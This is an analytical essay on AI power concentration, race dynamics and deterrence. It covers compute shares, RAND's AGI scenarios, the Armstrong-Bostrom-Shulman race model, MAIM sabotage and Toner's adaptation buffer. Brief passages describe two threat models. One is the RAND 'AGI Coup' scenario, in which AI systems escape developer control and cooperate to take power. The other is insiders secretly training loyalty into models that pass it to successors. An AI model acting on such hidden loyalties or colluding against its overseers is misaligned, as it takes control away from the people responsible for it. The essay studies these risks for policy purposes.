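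Training has become cheaper, but the capacity to run copies of a model has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of it serves customers abroad, but they depend on the companies and on the US government for continued access.

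### Whether a lead compounds

A lead in AI might also help a state extend that lead. Pilz and colleagues describe how in a footnote. If models become good enough to do research on chips and training methods, the largest investors can run more and better automated researchers than anyone else. Their discoveries make the next model better or cheaper, and that model is a better researcher. Efficiency gains that now reach everyone eventually would then go first to whoever was already ahead.

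In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely, which he calls a "decisive strategic advantage". In his account, whether a project gains one depends largely on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far behind the second project is. If the transition takes days and the second project is six months behind, the leader finishes without a rival. If it takes decades, several projects will probably finish at about the same time.

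A leader's advantage can grow even if the follower stays the same amount of time behind. If the follower is always six months behind and training efficiency doubles every year, the leader's methods are 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If progress speeds up until efficiency doubles every three months, they are four times as efficient.

Automated research does not guarantee such a speed-up, because discoveries get harder to make. Suppose the last doubling of efficiency took 12 months and lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, it takes 9 months, and the one after that takes less than 7. If it requires 3 times as much, it takes 18 months, and progress keeps slowing. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If doubling the number of researchers on the same chips gets only 1.4 times as much done,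 the next doubling takes almost 13 months even when it requires only 1.5 times as much research, so progress slows in that case too.

Researchers used AI heavily in 2026, but there is no clear sign that the process sustains itself. In October Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. The measure also tracks use, which may grow much faster than discoveries. In mathematics, the share of new papers posted online that acknowledged help from AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

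If a self-sustaining loop had begun, the best scores should be rising increasingly fast. On Epoch's general index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 12 points a year over the first interval and about 16 over the second. Since each score is uncertain by several points, the difference could easily be chance.

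No developer was pulling ahead of the others either. In mid-September Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by only two points overall and trailed it by three on software engineering, which matters a great deal for automating AI research. Growth in chip supply has not sped up. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

These scores cover released models, and a company may have a better one that it uses only internally. A loop that began in the summer of 2026 might not show up in them yet. Both companies also have newer models than they did in September, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of them.

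The leaders' advantage also compounds in a slower way that is easier to see, because what customers pay them helps fund their next models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Followers can offset this with state support or investors' money, but they need a great deal of it.

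Even a very large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not take over the world. Rivals can also copy or steal the leader's technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the second country still has time to catch up.

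### How many countries train large models

Counts of large models give a rough idea of how many states could become centers of power through AI. Training at a fixed scale has spread. The number of known models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP rose from 2 in 2017 to 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. Training at this scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which is now well within the reach of a university or a medium-sized company.

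Fewer countries meet the threshold as it rises. The first row of the table combines Epoch AI's May 2025 count with the national figures in its *Data on AI Models*, which come from a later list.

| Training compute | Known models | Where their developers are |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Probably at least 324 by May 2025 | Over half in the US and a quarter in China, with 45 models from the EU and 41 from the UK |
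| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 30 by 2025 | The US, China and probably France |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | First in February 2025, about 30 projected by the start of 2027 | Only the US, as far as public estimates go |

Nobody has a complete count of the organisations that have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP, because many developers keep their training compute secret. When Epoch AI searched for such models, it reviewed every recent release from seven developers that it knew had enough hardware. Six are American (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) and one, ByteDance, is Chinese. Epoch checked other developers more briefly. The true number is now higher than Epoch found, since Mistral's Large 4, for example, probably passed the threshold in October 2026.

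In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used the most compute. Both are from Elon Musk's company xAI. The projection of about 30 models above that threshold is uncertain, and Epoch AI considers a range of 10 to 80 plausible. The highest public estimates for models from outside the United States are little more than a third of 10²⁶ FLOP.

National totals can mislead about who controls the models. Our World in Data assigns each model to the country of its authors' main organisation. Britain's 41 models probably include many from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a related Epoch dataset of notable models, warns that the dataset is hand-selected and not a census.

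Total training compute shows the concentration more clearly than the number of models, since a model just above a threshold adds as much to that number as one fifty times larger. Dror Poleg's data dashboard adds up the training compute of Epoch's notable models by country. In August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total.

AI supercomputers are split about 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If the last 10% is spread over many countries, the result is about 1.7, meaning the machines are as concentrated as if 1.7 equal states owned them all. Location is an imperfect stand-in for control, but no plausible correction would raise the result to five or six.

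Cheaper training seems to have left the United States and China in the lead, with many other states dependent on them rather than equal to them. China is a good deal weaker than the United States and still needs foreign chips and rented machines. Switzerland and France can train their own models, but they use Nvidia's chips to do it. Companies all over the world run Chinese open-weight models or buy access to American ones.

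Countries that depend on others for AI still have some bargaining power. Those that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers can play them off against each other, and the Netherlands and Japan make machines that the chip industry cannot do without. This may give such countries more freedom to act, but it does not make them leading AI powers.

### RAND's eight futures

Much more capable AI could change these proportions. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out eight scenarios for a world with AGI, which it defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. It draws on published work and 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and arranges the scenarios by whether one actor or several lead the development and by who gains from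 it.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Outcome | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The US and its allies gain | Allies restrict chips together, and defence keeps pace with attack |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China | China draws roughly level with the US | AGI stays expensive, so only large companies and states can build it |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states and private groups | States lose power to private groups | AGI is cheap and controls on chips fail |
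| The Corked Bottle | Several countries | A treaty slows development, but the US and China evade it | An early accident causes alarm, and AGI is hard to build |
| The New '90s | The US | The US dominates | Rivals are more than a year behind and cannot get enough chips |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China gains | AGI suits centralised governments, which handle the disruption better |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | AI systems take power from every state | Developers fail to control their systems, which cooperate with one another |
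| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US is ahead | China risks war to avoid falling behind for good | Control of key supplies can stop a rival's progress |

None of the four scenarios with several developers ends with many great powers of comparable strength. In Cold War 2, the necessary chips and knowledge are fairly widely available, but the expense leaves only two leading states. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap enough for almost anyone, and power moves from states to companies, criminals and political radicals. Cheap AI could therefore weaken the great powers without making any other state a great power.

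The study's design partly explains why it doesn't include a multipolar world. Pavel and colleagues asked whether the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose or development stops, so a future in which India, Japan and Europe become the United States' equals had no separate category. They also chose scenarios for their impact, regardless of how likely they were, and say the list is not exhaustive.

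They partly accept the argument that cheaper training spreads power, writing that cheaper and easier training might make it difficult for a single actor such as the United States to dominate. But if no single state dominates, there could just as easily be two leading states as many. They also leave open whether a close follower would get most of the benefits of AGI without being first. Authoritarian Advantage lends some support to that possibility, because in it China gains largely by using AI across its economy and exporting it, much as Horowitz's theory would predict.

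On current evidence, the Cold War 2 scenario makes the most realistic assumption about cost, though China has not reached the parity it describes. The Wild Frontier scenario would require cheap AGI and enough chips to run it. Cheaper models that only match last year's best would not be enough.

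## Whether one, a few or many builders make for a more stable world

Two leading states with many others dependent on them could make for a peaceful world or a very dangerous one. The fifth premise, that the spread of power makes the world more stable (or less), is hard to assess because "stable" can mean at least four things here:

1. The leading states do not go to war with each other.
2. Developers do not race so hard that they neglect safety.
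3. No small group causes a catastrophe.
4. Nobody seizes power so completely that others can never take it back.

Changing how many builders have powerful AI can reduce one risk and increase another. If one company had the only powerful model, it would have nobody to race against, and terrorists could not download the model. But the company's directors, or the government that controls them, would be well placed to seize power, and a rival state might bomb the data centres to prevent that. If everyone had the model, it would be harder for anyone to use it to rule the rest, but any terrorist group could use it too.

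### Two great powers, many or one

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about how the number of great powers affects the risk of war. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Waltz argued that a world with two is more stable because each knows which state threatens it and responds quickly to anything the other does, anywhere in the world. This produces frequent crises, which Waltz preferred to letting a threat grow unopposed until it led to war. Both powers are also so much stronger than their allies that losing one ally changes little. In his 1979 book he contrasted this with 1914, when Germany depended too heavily on Austria-Hungary to risk losing it and followed it into war.

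Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They reasoned that a state has limited attention to give other states. With two great powers, each can concentrate on its only rival, but with six, each can give any one of the others a fifth of its attention on average. If a quarrel needs some minimum share of attention to escalate into war, fewer quarrels will escalate. They also expected slower arms races, because when one of several rivals buys weapons, only some of those weapons threaten any particular neighbour. Deutsch and Singer did not expect a multipolar system to last forever, and their hopes for it depended on slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

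After the Soviet Union collapsed, William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with a single great power was safer still. The United States was so far ahead that no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, and lesser powers had less reason to fight one another when Washington could decide the outcome. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) replies that such a world avoids war between great powers but not other wars. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War, always against much weaker states. With no other great power to protect them, these states have a strong reason to get nuclear weapons.

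History cannot settle this debate, because the modern world has had only one bipolar period and one unipolar period, and nuclear weapons existed throughout almost all of both. Nobody can tell how much of the peace between the strongest states came from how many of them there were and how much came from the fear of nuclear war.

The arguments also apply only partly to AI. They are about states, which have territory and people that a rival can threaten, whereas a foreign government can usually deter an AI company only through the government of the country where the company operates. Waltz's argument also relies on each side knowing roughly how strong the other is. Armies take years to build, and spies can count them, but a thief with a one-gigabit internet connection could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 in about three hours, so the number of states with a given ability could change without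 anyone else noticing.

Deutsch and Singer's argument applies to rival governments but not to small groups. Divided attention may keep a country out of a war because war takes a whole country's effort, but a small group could release a pathogen without that. Wohlforth's argument requires a lead that others cannot close. America's share of the world's AI chips may be such a lead, but being four to seven months ahead in released models is not.

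### Bostrom's arguments for central control

The danger from small groups underlies a well-known argument for stronger control of technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would have used it, and civilisation might not have survived. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point produce an ability that makes devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no one can reliably enforce global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation if they could.

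In this argument, the risk depends heavily on how many people have access. If each of a thousand users independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 0.1%. With a million users, it is 63%. But Bostrom also considers a weapon that lets a great power destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, which would be dangerous even if only two states had it.

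A "singleton" could in principle deal with both cases. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. Because it would have no serious rivals, a singleton could end arms races and keep dangerous technology under control, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes or remove it if it became cruel. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good or bad. His remedy for the most easily made weapons would also require extreme surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledges that a government could easily abuse it.

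### A model of the race between developers

Bostrom also worked on a mathematical argument for fewer builders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

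Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all precautions, so if capabilities range over six points, skipping them seldom changes who wins.

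In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The chance of a disaster also rises by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop lowering their safety when the two effects balance:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

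If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about its own carelessness, while the benefit of neglecting safety stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.5.

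| What the teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams than when there are fewer. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is the paper's most surprising result, since people often propose openness as a way to make a race safer.

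If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends only on its lead over the second team. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is at least 0.5 points ahead can take every precaution, while a lead of 0.1 points gives s = 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. This version probably best matches today's AI industry, because companies publish test scores within hours of a release. Cheap training therefore makes the race more dangerous if it lets another team get close to the leader. A thousand firms adapting Kimi K3 would not increase n, the number of teams in the race, because none of them could finish first.

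The percentages are unreliable as forecasts because the model assumes a single finish line, a winner who takes everything and precautions that always slow development. If powerful AI arrives through many small advances, a developer loses little by coming second on one of them and has less reason to take risks. The model also leaves out that a company that causes an accident may lose customers or face new laws.

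### When few builders are dangerous

The race model assigns a value to a successful AI but leaves out what its owner does with it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the danger that someone could use AI to seize a country or keep it under illegal rule. Anyone who tries this now needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need them.

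Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. An insider at an AI company could secretly train loyalty into a model, which might pass it on when it helps build later models. Or a handful of people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design to themselves.

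Having several builders helps most against hidden loyalties in a model and exclusive access to it, because other developers can use their own comparable models to inspect or resist it. It helps much less against a president who buys obedient military systems from five competing companies. Preventing that depends on whether the systems refuse illegal orders and whether courts, legislators and independent auditors can check that they do.

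A single leader also gives other states a reason to attack before it is too late. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, says that if only the United States had artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, China would see a risk that the Communist Party would lose power or that the country would cease to be a great power. But the paper argues that the danger depends on the size of the gap, and that reaching ASI a week earlier would not automatically be decisive. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China probably has little reason to fear either outcome.

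By this argument, a close follower makes war less likely because it doesn't expect to become helpless. In the race model, however, a close follower also makes the leader careless, which can raise the risk of an accident.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most widely discussed proposal for managing this rivalry is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage by rivals should deter a state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Rivals could begin with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

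MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the examples of US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work. It argues that such a balance is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

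*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states already have this ability. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A company could protect itself better, but doing so would be expensive and slow it down. The paper proposes a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people.

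RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the first to criticize the proposal, publishing *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* within days of its release. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which a government should attack. A state might also race to finish before its rival can strike. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

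Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state goes ahead. The state would have to spend some of its research money on protection, and it might choose safer methods that were less likely to provoke an attack. They also say that the race itself creates the danger of attacks based on poor intelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce that danger.

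That is a reasonable answer to some of the objections, but a country would still have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason, or it might miss a new training method and fail to act in time. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better methods can produce an unexpected advance without many of them. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

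Cheaper training makes this worse, though at first only for abilities that are no longer at the frontier. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need a 260-megawatt site, which would be very hard to hide from spy satellites. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, three years later the same ability would need about 6,900 H100s instead of 186,000, and an ordinary commercial data centre could supply the 10 megawatts to run them. No state could watch every such data centre in the world, let alone threaten to destroy them all.

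How much this matters depends on what the threat is meant to prevent. If a state fears only that a rival will get far ahead, it can ignore small projects that repeat what it could do three years ago. But if the danger is that a developer may lose control of autonomous AI research, then a small project that crosses the red line years later is dangerous too. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to get through the years until states have a system they can verify, and falling costs give states a reason to set up that system sooner.

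Dispersing the frontier itself would have a different effect, because a training run spread over two dozen sites gives an attacker more targets and is harder to stop with a single strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a missile attack would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

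Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by attacking it. He argues that the Cold War never became open war between the two sides because neither could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal policy. He would add formal promises that neither country will attack the other's AI projects, better intelligence and enough investment to keep up. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-based weapons. They do not claim that these measures would win the race or slow it down.

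The two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly a rival could gain total control. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment justifies a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could let one state leap ahead, probably over months to years. In 2026, the use of AI in research is rising but there is no clear sign of a self-sustaining loop, which so far fits Mazarr's view better. It would be unwise to rely on this evidence, since the loop may not have begun yet.

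If neither sabotage nor protection is reliable, governments can negotiate. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if China threatens to attack American AI projects, the United States will have to either keep racing and risk war or agree with China to develop AI more slowly. He thinks war would be so harmful that conceding some development is better. Such an agreement is easier with two leading states than with ten, because every state has to trust or inspect all the others, and the number of pairs rises from one to 45.

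### Offence, defence and the time to prepare

None of this stops a criminal group from misusing a model that anyone can download. Whether wide access leads to a catastrophe depends partly on whether the same ability helps defenders as much as attackers. In cybersecurity it may, because a software company can use a strong model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker with a weaker model finds it.

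Defence is less promising in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model for predicting protein structure may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Vaccines also take months to test and manufacture. Some dangerous biological models may not need much computing power either. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute for AlphaFold, an early protein predictor from Google DeepMind, at only 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about $160 of H100 time at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, so keeping the number of frontier builders small would do little to prevent anyone from training a similar model.

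The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that terrorists may get dangerous AI and doubts that governments can keep it from them indefinitely. Nuclear controls have been costly, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments could at least partly enforce them because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The computing power needed for a given AI ability, by contrast, keeps shrinking. Toner asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank in the same way. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

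She therefore proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability in a frontier model and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. During this time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, they could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile masks and medicines. Few of these measures require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for reducing the harm an ability causes, however far it has spread, because controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

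The length of the buffer depends on the attacker. A well-funded criminal group can rent enough chips to run a large open-weight model, so it waits roughly the four to seven months by which open models lag closed ones. Someone who wants to run the model at home, where no provider can watch or cut off access, has to wait until it fits on a gaming computer, which Toner thinks often takes only a couple of years.

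Suppose that 10,000 hospitals and water companies have a weakness that a new model can exploit, and that every three months half of those still exposed repair it. The table shows how many remain exposed when attackers get the same ability.

| When the repairs begin | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months after the ability appears | 6,300 | 62 |
| When the ability appears | 4,000 | 39 |
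| 6 months before it appears | 990 | 10 |

The starting date hardly matters when there are two years to prepare, but with only four months, a developer that takes two months to notice what its model can do, or to tell anyone, leaves another 2,300 organisations exposed. The real numbers would probably be worse, because the last organisations to make repairs often have old machines they cannot easily update or replace. If the defence is a vaccine that takes a year to develop, four months is too short to produce any doses unless somebody had started early.

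Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while and delay open releases, so that attackers get the ability later. Evaluators can predict specific dangers sooner, for instance by testing whether a model helps novices with biological work. She supports such limited delays and objects only to making permanent control the goal. She concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly and several dangers arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

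A short lag weakens Toner's strategy as much as permanent control, and she doesn't claim otherwise. She leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because society has much less experience of adapting to that. For misuse, the buffer still seems the more practical aim, since even a few extra months would protect thousands of organisations in the example.

### The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

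How much the leaders would lose by slowing down also depends on the lag. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

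If the leaders paused for six months and everyone else kept improving at the same speed, followers two years behind would still be 18 months behind at the end, while followers four months behind would catch up after four months and finish two months ahead. Working at half speed for a year would also set the leaders back six months.

Followers would probably not catch up quite so fast, because they would have fewer new methods and answers to borrow from the leaders and would have to run more experiments themselves. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest time the leaders could keep their position than to the most likely time.

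Companies behave as if their lead limits how cautious they can be. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This is what the race model predicts for a developer with a rival close behind. Short pauses are still possible. In August OpenAI announced it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. A delay of that length would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead.

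How much a pause helps defenders also depends on its timing. If the leaders stop before they reach a dangerous ability, attackers also get it later, and defenders gain time as long as they know what to prepare for. If the leaders stop afterwards, followers can still reproduce the ability on schedule. The pause would then prevent further dangers, but delaying the spread of the existing ability would require keeping the model private and stopping distillation.

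If other developers were two years behind, a few American companies could agree among themselves to pause for six months and still keep most of their lead. If the gap were only four months, they would want the leading Chinese developers to pause too, and both governments would need some way to check that everyone had stopped.
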